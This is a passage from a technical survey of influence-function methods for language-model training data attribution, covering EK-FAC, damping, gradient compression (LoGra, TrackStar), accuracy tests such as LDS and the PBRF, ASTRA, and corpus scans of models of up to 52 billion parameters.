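EK-FAC was also designed to keep the curvature estimate current during training, which influence functions don't need. Recomputing the eigenvectors takes much more computation than updating the eigenvalues, so an optimizer can update the eigenvalues at every step and the eigenvectors only occasionally. In one test that computed the eigenvectors only once, at the start of training, K-FAC's eigenvalues soon drifted away from the true ones, while EK-FAC's stayed much closer. A finished model's curvature doesn't change, so influence functions gain only the better fit.

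### The damped inverse

Damping complicates K-FAC because $\mathbf{A}\otimes\mathbf{S}+\lambda\mathbf{I}$ is not a Kronecker product, so it can't be inverted by inverting two small factors separately. Martens and Grosse mostly avoided the problem by adding a multiple of the identity, proportional to $\sqrt\lambda$, to each factor. The Kronecker product of the damped factors contains $\mathbf{A}\otimes\mathbf{S}+\lambda\mathbf{I}$ plus two unwanted terms. In training, this often worked better than exact damping, for reasons they found "somewhat mysterious". The approximation is harder to justify for influence functions, because $\lambda$ is part of the definition of the PBRF and the unwanted terms would change the quantity we are estimating.

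With an eigendecomposition, exact damping is trivial. Damping changes only the eigenvalues, so

$$(\mathbf{G}_\ell+\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{v} \approx (\mathbf{Q}_A\otimes\mathbf{Q}_S)(\mathbf{\Lambda}+\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}(\mathbf{Q}_A\otimes\mathbf{Q}_S)^\top\mathbf{v}.$$

Applying the damped inverse to $\mathbf{V}$ means computing $\mathbf{Q}_S^\top\mathbf{V}\mathbf{Q}_A$, dividing each entry by the matching eigenvalue plus $\lambda$, and rotating the result back by multiplying by $\mathbf{Q}_S$ on the left and $\mathbf{Q}_A^\top$ on the right. This takes four matrix multiplications, plus one division per weight.

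In the two-by-two example, the eigenvectors of $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{S}$ are the coordinate axes, so EK-FAC averages the squares of the original gradient entries and recovers the eigenvalues exactly. With a damping of 0.025, the inverses are as follows.

| Weight | Eigenvalue, exact and EK-FAC | Eigenvalue, K-FAC | Damped inverse, exact and EK-FAC | Damped inverse, K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
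| Input 1 to output 1 | 3/4 | 9/16 | 1.29 | 1.70 |
| Input 1 to output 2 | 0 | 3/16 | 40 | 4.71 |
| Input 2 to output 1 | 0 | 3/16 | 40 | 4.71 |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 3.64 | 11.43 |

K-FAC's eigenvalues are each off by $\frac3{16}$, but this affects the inverse unevenly. The inverse is 1.3 times too large in the steepest direction, 8.5 times too small in the two flat ones, and 3.1 times too large in the remaining one. Inverting magnifies errors in small eigenvalues, which affects influence functions because they depend on the inverse.

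This can change how training examples rank. Suppose a query has $-\nabla f = (4,0,0,1)$, so it depends mostly on the first weight and a little on the fourth. A prose example has loss gradient $(1,0,0,0)$ and a code example has $(0,0,0,1)$. The exact scores are $4\times1.29 = 5.16$ for prose and 3.64 for code, but K-FAC gives 6.81 for prose and 11.43 for code, which reverses the order.

### What the correction cannot repair

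The example is favorable to EK-FAC because K-FAC already had the right eigenvectors and only the eigenvalues needed fixing. Hong and colleagues stress that EK-FAC rescales K-FAC's directions but never rotates them. If the true directions of curvature don't have a Kronecker structure, EK-FAC can't recover them.

EK-FAC's correction can have no effect. Suppose $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{g}$ are always equal, with value $(2,1)$ half the time and $(2,-1)$ the other half. Then $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{S}$ are both diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and K-FAC's eigenvalues are 16, 4, 4 and 1. The vector $\mathbf{a}\otimes\mathbf{g}$ is $(4,2,2,1)$ or $(4,-2,-2,1)$, and the averages of its squared entries are also 16, 4, 4 and 1, so EK-FAC returns the same matrix as K-FAC. The exact block has eigenvalues 17, 8, 0 and 0, because the second and third entries are always equal and the first is always four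 times the fourth. Raising the second weight and lowering the third by the same amount therefore has no effect on the loss, to second order, but both methods assign that direction a curvature of 4. With a damping of 0.025, the exact inverse there is 40 and the approximate one is 0.25, about 160 times too small.

George and colleagues note in a footnote that a better approximation of $\mathbf{G}$ need not give a better approximation of $\mathbf{G}^{-1}\mathbf{v}$. Their proof covers only $\mathbf{G}$, so it does not establish whether the eigenvalue correction improves influence scores on a real network. However, Hong and colleagues found that K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues caused most of the error in their influence scores.

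### Counting the storage

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs illustrates what the factorisation saves. Ignoring the constants, the layer has 67 million weights, so its full block of $\mathbf{G}$ has 67 million squared, or about 4.5 quadrillion, entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take 18 petabytes.

K-FAC's two factors have $4{,}096^2$ and $16{,}384^2$ entries, about 285 million in total. EK-FAC stores two eigenvector matrices of the same sizes and one eigenvalue per weight, for a total of about 352 million entries, or 1.4 gigabytes. The reduction in operations is even larger, from roughly $3\times10^{23}$ for inverting the full block to roughly $4\times10^{12}$ for decomposing the two factors.

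Most of the remaining storage comes from the larger factor. Grosse and colleagues give EK-FAC's storage per weight as $\frac MP+\frac PM+1$, which is 5.25 for this layer and would be 3 if the layer had as many inputs as outputs. About five extra numbers per weight is still a lot to store when a model has tens of billions of weights.

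## Applying EK-FAC to models of up to 52 billion parameters

According to Grosse and colleagues, the largest models studied with influence functions before 2023 were vision models with 300 million parameters. They applied the method to four language models that Anthropic had developed for research, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. All four were smaller than the model behind the assistant that wrote many of the test replies. The influential sequences changed a lot with model size, so Grosse and colleagues were unsure how far their results applied to that larger model.

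Their method has three steps. They fit EK-FAC to the model, which is expensive but happens only once. For each query they compute one IHVP, and then they take its dot product with the gradient of every candidate training sequence:

$$\mathbf{v}_q = (\hat{\mathbf{G}}+\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\nabla f(\theta^s), \qquad \mathcal{I}_f(z_m) \approx -\mathbf{v}_q^\top\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_m,\theta^s).$$

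Here $\hat{\mathbf{G}}$ is the EK-FAC approximation of $\mathbf{G}$, and each $z_m$ is a 512-token stretch of pretraining text. *Usable XAI* (2024), a survey of explanation methods, includes a small version of the same procedure in which 100 candidate examples share one query-side product.

The second step now takes little compute. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the four matrix multiplications in the damped inverse take about as much arithmetic as a forward and backward pass through that layer on a few dozen sequences. LiSSA needs far more because it takes thousands of steps.

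### Fitting EK-FAC to a transformer

The original K-FAC derivation covers a plain stack of layers that process one input vector at a time. A transformer, the standard design for language models, applies the same weights at every position in the text. Each of its layers also combines attention, which lets each position draw on earlier ones, with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

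Grosse and colleagues computed influence only for the MLP weights and treated all other parameters, including the attention weights, as fixed. They did this because MLPs contain most of a transformer's parameters and earlier work had located factual knowledge there. Gradients still pass through the attention layers, so the model's existing attention computation affects the scores. But the scores leave out any effect a training sequence would have by changing the attention weights, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that this probably misses some patterns of influence. The omission may matter most for behavior that relies on attention, such as copying a phrase from earlier in the text.

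Sharing weights across positions complicates the curvature. The pseudo-gradient of one MLP weight matrix is a sum with one term per token,

$$\mathcal{D}\theta_\ell = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{a}_t\otimes\mathbf{g}_t,$$

and the average square of a sum depends on how its terms are correlated. Suppose that in some direction every token contributes $+1$ or $-1$. If the signs are independent, the square of the sum over 512 tokens averages 512. If all tokens in a sequence share a sign, it is always $512^2$, or 262,144. Grosse and colleagues expect both kinds of direction in a real model: those for grammatical roles might be largely independent from token to token, while those for the topic of a passage would be correlated over long distances. No single scaling factor can correct both.

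Earlier extensions of K-FAC to image and recurrent networks handled shared weights with extra probabilistic assumptions, but it wasn't clear that these hold for transformers. Grosse and colleagues used the eigenvalue correction instead. They fitted the factors $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{S}$ as if every token were an independent example, and took the eigenvectors from those factors. They then fitted the eigenvalues using the exact pseudo-gradients, summed over all the tokens in a sequence. In the example, this gives the correct values, 512 for the first direction and 262,144 for the second. An error remains wherever the correlations between tokens don't align with the eigenvectors, which still come from the independent-token fit.

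*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* sets each layer's damping to 0.1 times the layer's mean eigenvalue. In the two-by-two example of prose and code, where the eigenvalues average 0.25, this gives 0.025. Under this rule, a direction with no curvature gets an inverse of 10 divided by the mean eigenvalue, and a direction with average curvature gets 0.91 divided by the mean, so a flat direction gets at most 11 times the weight of an average one. The rule also makes the PBRF's penalty on moving the parameters stronger in layers where the loss curves more.

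Grosse and colleagues made one more approximation to save storage on the 52-billion-parameter model. They kept two diagonal blocks of each factor and set the rest to zero, which treats half of a layer's inputs as uncorrelated with the other half, and does the same for its outputs. This cuts the storage for the illustrative layer from 5.25 extra numbers per weight to about 3.1. In a check with five queries on the 810-million-parameter model, the scores correlated slightly less well with those from full EK-FAC. They don't report the same check on the 52-billion-parameter model, where it would have needed the memory they were trying to save.

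### The cost of the training gradients

Because the IHVP takes so little compute, nearly all the remaining computation goes into the training gradients. Each candidate sequence needs its own forward and backward pass. Doing this for the whole pretraining corpus would take about as much compute as pretraining itself, and a simple search would repeat it for every query. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this computation.

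The first was to discard most of the corpus with TF-IDF, a classical search score that counts the words a document shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. Their version, adapted from BM25, adds up a weight for every query token that appears in the document. The weight simplifies to

$$\mathrm{IDF}(t) = \log\frac{C+1}{n_t+0.5},$$

where $C$ is the number of documents and $n_t$ is the number that contain token $t$. In a corpus of 10 million documents, a token that appears in half of them has a weight of 0.7, and one that appears in only 1,000 has a weight of 9.2. For each query, they kept the 10,000 sequences with the highest scores and computed gradients only for those.

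Filtering training sequences by word matching makes the search feasible, but it biases the results. If two queries have different influential sequences, the difference may come from the filter rather than the model. The filter also removes passages that express a similar idea in different words. This is a serious problem for a study of how abstractly models generalize, because those passages would show abstract generalization.

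Query batching avoids the need for the filter. The gradient of a training sequence doesn't depend on the query, so one pass over the corpus can serve many queries if all their IHVPs fit in memory. Only a handful would fit at full size, and Grosse and colleagues found that loading gradients from disk was slower than recomputing them, so they compressed the IHVPs.

For one layer, $\mathbf{v}_q$ is a matrix with the same shape as the weights. Before the inverse is applied, the query's gradient is a sum of one outer product per token, so its rank is at most the number of tokens in the query, which is typically far smaller than the dimensions of the matrix. EK-FAC's inverse removes this limit because it divides every entry by a different number, but the result was still close to low-rank. Grosse and colleagues approximated it as $\mathbf{L}\mathbf{R}^\top$, where $\mathbf{L}$ and $\mathbf{R}$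 have 32 columns each. For the illustrative layer, this reduces storage from 67 million numbers to 655,360, about 100 times fewer. On the 52-billion-parameter model, the approximation caused negligible error in the final scores.

The low-rank form also simplifies the dot product. A training token with input activations $\mathbf{a}$ and output gradient $\mathbf{g}$ contributes $\mathbf{g}^\top\mathbf{L}\mathbf{R}^\top\mathbf{a}$, the dot product of the length-32 vectors $\mathbf{L}^\top\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{R}^\top\mathbf{a}$. A program can therefore score a sequence without forming its 67-million-entry gradient for that layer.

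Hundreds of compressed queries fit in memory at once, which made unfiltered scans practical. Grosse and colleagues estimated that for most queries, about 5 million unfiltered sequences would contain ten at least as influential as the top ten from the TF-IDF filter. They scanned at least 10 million sequences, or roughly 5 billion tokens. This was a fraction of the pretraining corpus, so they probably missed some more influential sequences.

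### Splitting a score by layer and token

Because K-FAC and EK-FAC treat layers separately, their scores are easy to split. With $\mathbf{q} = -\nabla f$ and $\mathbf{r}_{\ell,t}$ for the part of the training gradient that arises in layer $\ell$ at token $t$,

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) \approx \sum_\ell\sum_t \mathbf{q}_\ell^\top(\hat{\mathbf{G}}_\ell+\lambda_\ell\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{r}_{\ell,t}.$$

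Each term belongs to one layer and one token. The inverse of the full curvature matrix would mix layers, so the terms would not separate this cleanly. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread about evenly over the layers on average, so the common shortcut of computing it for the last layer only would discard most of it.

The token scores are easy to misread because the activations at a token carry information from all the earlier tokens, and the gradient there carries information from all the later predictions. If attention gathers the meaning of a sentence at its full stop, the full stop could get a high score even though deleting it would change little. The highlighted token is also one place too early, because the weights at each position are used to predict the next token. When "President George Washington" is influential because the model has to predict "George", the highlight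 falls on "President". Grosse and colleagues learned little from the signs of individual token scores, and used the scores mainly to find which part of a passage mattered.

They also tried defining a token's influence more directly, as the effect of removing it. When the token is a prediction target, this means dropping its term from the loss. They move the parameters a small distance $\alpha$ along $\mathbf{v}_q$, a direction that makes the query's completion more likely, and measure how much more likely each training token becomes. That change divided by $\alpha$ is the token's influence as a target. Running the text through the model once at each parameter setting gives this influence for every token. They could not find a definition that satisfied them for a token as an input, and settled on shrinking the vector that represents it.

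The two approaches can give different results. For the prompt "Water is composed of" with the completion "hydrogen and oxygen", the most influential sequence for the 52-billion-parameter model contained nearly the same statement. The simple split gave a high score to "of", the position from which the model predicts "hydrogen". With the direct definitions, "water" had the highest influence as an input and "hydrogen" the highest as a target. Most of the published highlights still use the simple split.

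Token scores were also used to filter the results. Sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens often looked irrelevant to the query, so Grosse and colleagues marked a sequence as spurious if the L2 norm of its token scores divided by their L1 norm exceeded 2/3. This excludes a sequence whose influence is shared equally by two tokens (0.71) but keeps one where it is shared equally by three (0.58). The filter makes the published examples somewhat cleaner than the raw rankings, but Grosse and colleagues didn't establish whether the excluded sequences were errors in the estimate or real influence.

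### Storing smaller gradients

With query batching, a query that arrives after the scan requires another scan. Saving every training gradient would avoid this. However, for a model with 8 billion parameters, a single gradient takes 16 gigabytes at half precision, and 10 million of them would take 160 petabytes.

*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn et al., 2024) introduced LoGra, which shrinks gradients before storing them. For each token, it multiplies $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{g}$ by two small fixed matrices, and it stores the sum of the resulting outer products. The arithmetic resembles query batching, but LoGra uses the same projection for every query instead of fitting $\mathbf{L}$ and $\mathbf{R}$ to each one, so the stored gradients can be reused. For a new query, LoGra only has to compute the query's small gradient and compare it with the stored ones. The curvature matrix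 of the projected gradients is also small enough to compute without the Kronecker approximation.

They compared LoGra with EK-FAC on Llama3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, using a billion tokens of web text and one A100 GPU.

| Method | Queries scored together | Storage | Sequence–query pairs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 4 | 89 GB | 12.2 |
| LoGra | 4 | 3.5 TB | 1,600 |
| LoGra | 256 | 3.5 TB | 79,000 |

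The 6,500-fold improvement that Choe and colleagues claim compares the last row with the first. With four queries in both, the improvement is about 130-fold. Compressing the EK-FAC queries to rank 32 would probably narrow the gap further, since many more queries could then share each training gradient. LoGra also needs a first pass to compute and store the gradients, which takes about 59 hours for a billion tokens at its best reported speed. That pass is needed only once, while Choe and colleagues estimate that EK-FAC would need 11,300 GPU-hours for every 256 queries.

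Grosse and colleagues doubted that low-dimensional projections would preserve enough information, because the inverse curvature matrix makes most directions roughly equally important. Choe and colleagues reply that damping already removes many directions. In their analysis, a direction with curvature $\mu$ contributes in proportion to $\mu/(\mu+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the damping. A direction whose curvature is a hundredth of $\lambda$ therefore contributes about 1 per cent of its undamped value, so projecting it away loses little information.

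This argument favors projecting onto the directions of steepest curvature, but Choe and colleagues used random projections for their large models. On GPT-2, a small language model, random projections had worked better than projections based on K-FAC's eigenvectors. They suspect this was because their K-FAC fit ignored weight sharing across tokens, the same problem that led Grosse and colleagues to use exact pseudo-gradients. In Choe and colleagues' tests against retraining on small models, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC.

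Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied random projection to a full pretraining corpus with a method called TrackStar. It covers all of a model's parameters except the token embeddings, so, unlike the 2023 scans, it includes attention. TrackStar first divides each entry of the gradient by its typical size, which the optimizer already estimates during training, and randomly projects the result to 65,536 numbers. It then multiplies this vector by the inverse square root of a curvature matrix and scales it to length 1. The score is the dot product of two such vectors.

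That curvature matrix is an empirical Fisher matrix that combines one matrix from the training data with one from the queries. The query matrix gets 90 or 99 per cent of the weight, so features common to all the queries, such as the wording of a question template, count for less. Scaling the vectors to length 1 stops long or odd passages with large gradients from dominating every list of results. However, a TrackStar score no longer estimates a change in log-probability and is useful only for ranking.

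Chang and colleagues searched all 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) that they had used to train an 8-billion-parameter model. This is about 30 times as much text as a 10-million-sequence scan covers. The stored gradients took 87 terabytes. Results for this model were still improving when the projection reached 65,536 dimensions, the largest size that memory allowed. This gives some support to Grosse and colleagues' doubts about small projections.

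### Open-source libraries

By 2026, researchers could run most of these methods with public code. Kronfluence is a PyTorch library for K-FAC and EK-FAC influence functions. It can compress gradients to low rank and spread the work over several GPUs, but it doesn't save training gradients to disk. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a newer library from the research group EleutherAI, supports EK-FAC and includes the first open-source version of TrackStar. It can save gradients to disk for repeated queries, or stream through the training data and keep only the scores, which avoids compression and needs little storage. It can also separate the gradients of individual attention heads.

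Quirke and colleagues tested how large a model Bergson and Kronfluence could each handle without modification on one machine with eight A100 GPUs. Both libraries completed EK-FAC on a model with 14 billion parameters, about a quarter of the size that Grosse and colleagues reached. With plain dot products between gradients, which need no curvature matrix, Bergson handled 72 billion parameters and Kronfluence 32 billion. Bergson's own developers ran these tests, but the difference between the methods appears in both libraries, which suggests that on a single machine the memory for EK-FAC's matrices limits model size more than the training gradients do.

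## Accuracy tests against a computable target

An influence score predicts how a model would behave if its training data had been different. Checking this prediction by leave-one-out retraining takes too much compute for a large language model and is often too noisy even for a small network. Researchers therefore choose a target they can compute for many training examples or groups of examples, and correlate the influence estimates with it. The choice of target matters because a method can do well on one and badly on another.

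### Agreement with the PBRF

Grosse and colleagues chose as their target the PBRF, the parameter change that comes from fitting one added example while staying close to the trained model. Computing it means solving a separate optimization problem for each added example, which can be done accurately only for small networks. They trained small MLPs on UCI regression datasets, MNIST and FashionMNIST, and the convolutional network ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The quantity $f$ was the loss on one test example. For 500 random training examples, they optimized the PBRF objective until it converged and computed the Pearson correlation between the resulting changes in $f$ and the influence estimates. They repeated this 10 times with different test examples and averaged the correlations.

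The test compared EK-FAC with LiSSA and with a plain dot product of the two gradients, which amounts to replacing the curvature matrix with the identity. The dot product had the lowest correlation with the PBRF on every task, so the curvature matrix improves the estimates. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA and was orders of magnitude faster over the 10 measurements, even including the time to fit it.

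Grosse and colleagues then ran the same comparison on their 810-million-parameter language model, using five queries that included the shutdown dialogue. They couldn't be confident of solving the PBRF problem exactly at this size, so they approximated the solution with a large number of optimizer steps. The methods ranked in the same order as before. The top sequences from EK-FAC clearly shared words with the query, while those from the dot product had no noticeable relationship to it. Grosse and colleagues compared the two-block factors, which lowered accuracy slightly, only with full EK-FAC, not with the PBRF.

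These results show that EK-FAC is a good replacement for LiSSA, but they are weaker evidence that the scores are right. Pearson correlation ignores scale, so if every estimate were half its true size, the correlation would still be 1. The test therefore doesn't check whether a scaled influence of 0.1 means a change of 0.1 in log-probability.

The test also provides little evidence about accuracy at the top of the ranking, which is the part people read. If the language-model test drew its 500 sequences at random, as the small experiments did, the chance that at least one came from the most influential 0.01 per cent of the corpus is about 5 per cent. A corpus scan reports only the top few of 10 million sequences, so nearly all the sequences in such a test would be far less influential than those in the published results.

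The PBRF starts from the finished model, so even perfect agreement with it wouldn't show how training would have gone without a particular example. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with methods that follow the training run.

### Retraining on random subsets

The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, uses actual retraining but removes many examples at once. Researchers draw random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ of the training data, usually half of it each time, and train new models on each subset with several random seeds. They then compare the average outcome for a query with a prediction that simply adds up the scores of the examples in the subset:

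$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{\mathbb{E}_\xi\, f(\theta^s(S_j;\xi))\big\}_{j=1}^{M},\; \big\{\textstyle\sum_{z\in S_j}\tau(z)\big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big).$$

Here $\xi$ is the random seed, $\tau(z)$ is the score of example $z$, and $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings. The final value is an average over many queries.

We can compute the LDS for the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 6. There are six ways to keep two of the four points. Keeping 1 and 2 gives a mean of 1.5, whereas the influence formula predicts $3 - \frac14(0+3) = 2.25$. In all six cases, the formula predicts half the true change from the full mean of 3, but it ranks the subsets correctly, so the LDS is a perfect 1. Like the PBRF test, the LDS measures how well the formula ranks the changes and ignores errors in their size.

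The LDS differs from the PBRF mainly because it uses new models trained from scratch, so it includes the effects of a different starting point and of unfinished training, which the PBRF leaves out by design. It also removes half of the data, whereas the derivation assumes an infinitesimal change. The LDS still works because a model's predictions are roughly linear in which examples it trained on, and because the effect of a large group is much easier to distinguish from noise than the effect of one example. However, a single very inaccurate score can distort the sum for every subset that includes that example.

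Measuring LDS also takes a lot of compute. The GPT-2 experiment in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* required fine-tuning 1,000 models to get the true outcomes. This is impractical for a 52-billion-parameter model, so LDS results for influence functions come from much smaller models.

### Which approximation costs the most

A more accurate curvature matrix might not bring influence scores closer to the results of retraining, because the influence formula rests on assumptions that neural networks break. Hong and colleagues tested this on networks small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. They trained MLPs on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 pixels square, and varied the number of layers, their width and the length of training. For each setting they trained about 5,000 models, using 50 seeds on each of 100 random halves of the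 data.

The experiments covered four steps from the exact Hessian to K-FAC. The first step replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, and the second drops the blocks that pair different layers. The third gives EK-FAC, which approximates each layer's block using Kronecker-factored eigenvectors, and the fourth gives K-FAC, which also uses less accurate eigenvalues. More exact matrices generally gave a higher LDS, with the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton Hessian close together at the top and K-FAC at the bottom. The table gives each step's percentage of the total drop in LDS from the exact Hessian to K-FAC.

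| Network | Gauss-Newton Hessian | Separate layers | Kronecker eigenvectors | K-FAC eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 8, width 16, 10 epochs | 72 | 13 | −2 | 18 |
| Depth 8, width 16, 100 epochs | 19 | 26 | 30 | 24 |
| Depth 8, width 16, 1,000 epochs | 5 | 47 | 9 | 39 |
| Depth 4, width 16, 100 epochs | 40 | 25 | 12 | 24 |
| Depth 1, width 16, 100 epochs | 12 | 9 | 34 | 46 |
| Depth 1, width 32, 100 epochs | 12 | 47 | 10 | 31 |
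| Depth 1, width 64, 100 epochs | 19 | 25 | 21 | 35 |
| Depth 1, width 128, 100 epochs | 14 | 43 | 10 | 32 |

The paper's results support its abstract's claim that K-FAC's eigenvalues cause most of the curvature error, but not its claim that they cause most of the loss in influence quality. Hong and colleagues measured curvature error by multiplying a gradient by the approximate inverse and then by the exact Hessian, which should return the original gradient. K-FAC's eigenvalues caused between 35 and 70 per cent of that error, and more than half of it in five of the eight settings. They never caused more than 46 per cent of the LDS loss.

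Averaged over the eight settings, K-FAC's assumption that activations and gradients are independent accounts for about 46 per cent of the lost accuracy (the last two columns together), compared with 29 per cent for treating layers separately. The independence assumption is therefore probably the most damaging one in K-FAC. The eigenvalue correction recovers about two thirds of the accuracy lost to it, after which treating layers separately accounts for the larger loss on average.

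These averages are rough. With one hidden layer, the share of the gap due to separating layers goes from 9 to 47 to 25 to 43 per cent as the width increases, which looks more like noise than a trend. The table also shows only shares of the gap, not their absolute sizes. After 1,000 epochs all the methods had similar LDS values, so even a large share of the gap was a small difference in LDS.

The results may not carry over to language models. In the tested networks, the curvature between layers grew strongly with depth, which suggests that separating layers could hurt a model with dozens of them. However, the theory that supports separating layers applies to models with many output classes, so it may fit language models better than the digit task, which has only 10. Hong and colleagues also didn't test networks that share weights across positions. The benefit of correcting the eigenvalues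 is uncertain, since *Under the Influence* found no clear improvement from it on GPT-2-type models with compressed gradients.

### Correcting EK-FAC's inverse

More computation doesn't improve EK-FAC's answer, because its errors come from its assumptions, whereas LiSSA would eventually reach the exact damped inverse. A method called ASTRA, which *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* introduced, combines them by using EK-FAC to speed up LiSSA's iterations:

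$$\mathbf{x}_{k+1} = \mathbf{x}_k + \alpha\,(\hat{\mathbf{G}}+\tilde\lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\big[\mathbf{v} - (\tilde{\mathbf{G}}_k+\lambda\mathbf{I})\,\mathbf{x}_k\big].$$

The term in brackets is the part of the query gradient $\mathbf{v}$ that the current answer does not reproduce. ASTRA computes it with $\tilde{\mathbf{G}}_k$, a small-batch estimate of the true Gauss-Newton Hessian that makes none of K-FAC's assumptions. It then multiplies this error by the EK-FAC inverse, with a damping $\tilde\lambda$ that may differ from $\lambda$, to get the correction. If the iteration starts from zero with $\alpha = 1$ and $\tilde\lambda = \lambda$, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer.

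If $\alpha$ is 1 and EK-FAC's damped curvature in some direction is twice the true value, the first step gives half the right answer, the second three quarters and the third seven eighths. This holds whether the direction is steep or flat, whereas LiSSA is slow in flat directions. The experiments used a much smaller $\alpha$ of 0.01 and usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. The same $\alpha$ worked on all four datasets in the speed test, while the best value for LiSSA ranged from 0.01 to 1, and a poor choice lowered the LDS considerably.

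The experiments covered two regression tasks, MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, each with 100 random halves of the data and 100 queries. ASTRA's LDS was typically around 0.5, higher than EK-FAC's in almost every setting. Averaging the scores over several models trained with different seeds often raised it to 0.6. This reduces the error from the starting point, and it helped more when the inverse was accurate.

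The largest improvement was for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where the averaged ASTRA scores reached an LDS of 0.6 and EK-FAC reached 0.25. If the EK-FAC figure is for a single model, as it may be, averaging explains part of the difference. But EK-FAC is also known to work less well on convolutional networks, because they apply the same weights at every position in an image and K-FAC needs two extra assumptions to handle that. Transformers also share weights across positions, and Grosse and colleagues fitted their eigenvectors as if tokens were independent, which may reduce accuracy there too.

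These results also suggest that matching LiSSA isn't a very high standard. Stopping LiSSA after $J$ steps has about the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping. With $\alpha = 0.01$, this is 0.02 even after 5,000 steps. LiSSA did worse than a plain gradient dot product in some public comparisons, probably more because its iterations were stopped too early than because of a flaw in influence functions.

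Extra damping mostly affects flat directions, so the ASTRA experiments tested how much those directions matter. They computed influence for MNIST and FashionMNIST models using only the eigenvectors with curvature above a threshold, which ranged from $10^{-1}$ down to $10^{-5}$. Keeping only the steep directions lowered the LDS substantially. This result limits the argument by Choe and colleagues that projecting gradients to a small size loses little, because that argument covers only directions much flatter than the damping. The damping in these experiments was only $10^{-4}$, so a direction with a curvature of $10^{-3}$ still contributed 91 per cent of its undamped value.

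ASTRA is hard to use on large language models because each query needs its own few hundred steps. These steps add little computation when each query requires its own scan of the whole dataset, but they would make up a much larger share of the total when hundreds of queries share one scan, as in the 2023 work.

### Changing the loss and the token scores

Attribution accuracy depends on the choice of gradients as well as the inverse. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the gradients and the way token scores combine, then tested whether the resulting scores identified known source documents. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so the only possible sources were documents they had written. For a fact taught by $N$ documents, they measured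 recall as the fraction of those documents ranked in the top $N$.

On the function task, EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 with one document per fact to 0.45 with 50. The recall of TRAK, a method based on random projections, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. On a second task, with invented rules for sorting objects into queues, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32. BM25, which only matches words, did well on both tasks because the invented names were distinctive.

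Two changes helped a lot. The first replaces the usual loss, $-\log p$, with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The derivatives of these losses with respect to $p$ are $-\frac1p$ and $-\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$, so

$$\nabla_\theta\big(-\log p\big) = (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\log\tfrac{p}{1-p}\Big).$$

If the model has learned a fact and gives its key token a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the usual loss at that token is a hundredth of the gradient of the token's log-odds. Less predictable, unrelated tokens can then dominate the document's score. The second change averages the scores of only the highest-scoring tokens in each document.

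With 50 documents per fact and irrelevant documents that imitated the query's wording, plain gradient dot products had a recall of 0.01. Keeping the top 10 tokens raised recall to 0.30, the log-odds loss alone to 0.35, and both together to 1.00. Across several methods and datasets, the combination added 35 to 72 percentage points. In retraining tests on FTRACE-TREX, an existing fact-tracing benchmark, the log-odds loss also improved results for TRAK, EK-FAC and gradient dot products, by up to 4.9 times.

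Switching to log-odds moves the score away from the PBRF, because the model was trained on the usual loss. One more copy of a document that the model already predicts well would change the model very little, so an accurate PBRF estimate should be small. The document may still have taught the model the fact earlier in training, when $p$ was low, and removing the factor $1-p$ probably recovers some of that earlier influence. Redundancy causes a similar mismatch. If 50 documents teach the same fact, deleting one leaves 49, so a low score for each may be correct even though together they are the only source.

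In their 2023 scans, Grosse and colleagues marked a sequence as spurious when almost all of its influence came from a few tokens. This filter may have removed some real sources along with the errors, because Yu and colleagues found that the evidence for a fact is usually in a few tokens of a document.

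## Scans of pretraining text for copying, abstraction and reasoning

In a corpus scan, researchers estimate the influence of millions of training sequences on a query and read the highest-scoring ones. Grosse and colleagues ran such scans in 2023 on all four of their models, which had 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Their queries included one-line facts, such as what water is composed of, as well as computer code, word problems and role-play. They wanted to know whether a model's answers repeat particular passages or draw on something more general. If a model splices passages together, the highest-scoring sequences should contain nearly the same text as the answer. If it has learned a general idea, they should share the idea but not the wording.

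### How concentrated the influence is

For eight queries on the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues took the 500 highest scores from a scan of over 5 million sequences, which is about the top 0.01 per cent. They fitted several families of probability distribution to these scores, and a power law fitted best for most of the queries. Under a power law, the share of these top sequences with a score above $x$ is

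$$P(\text{score} > x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-(\alpha-1)},$$

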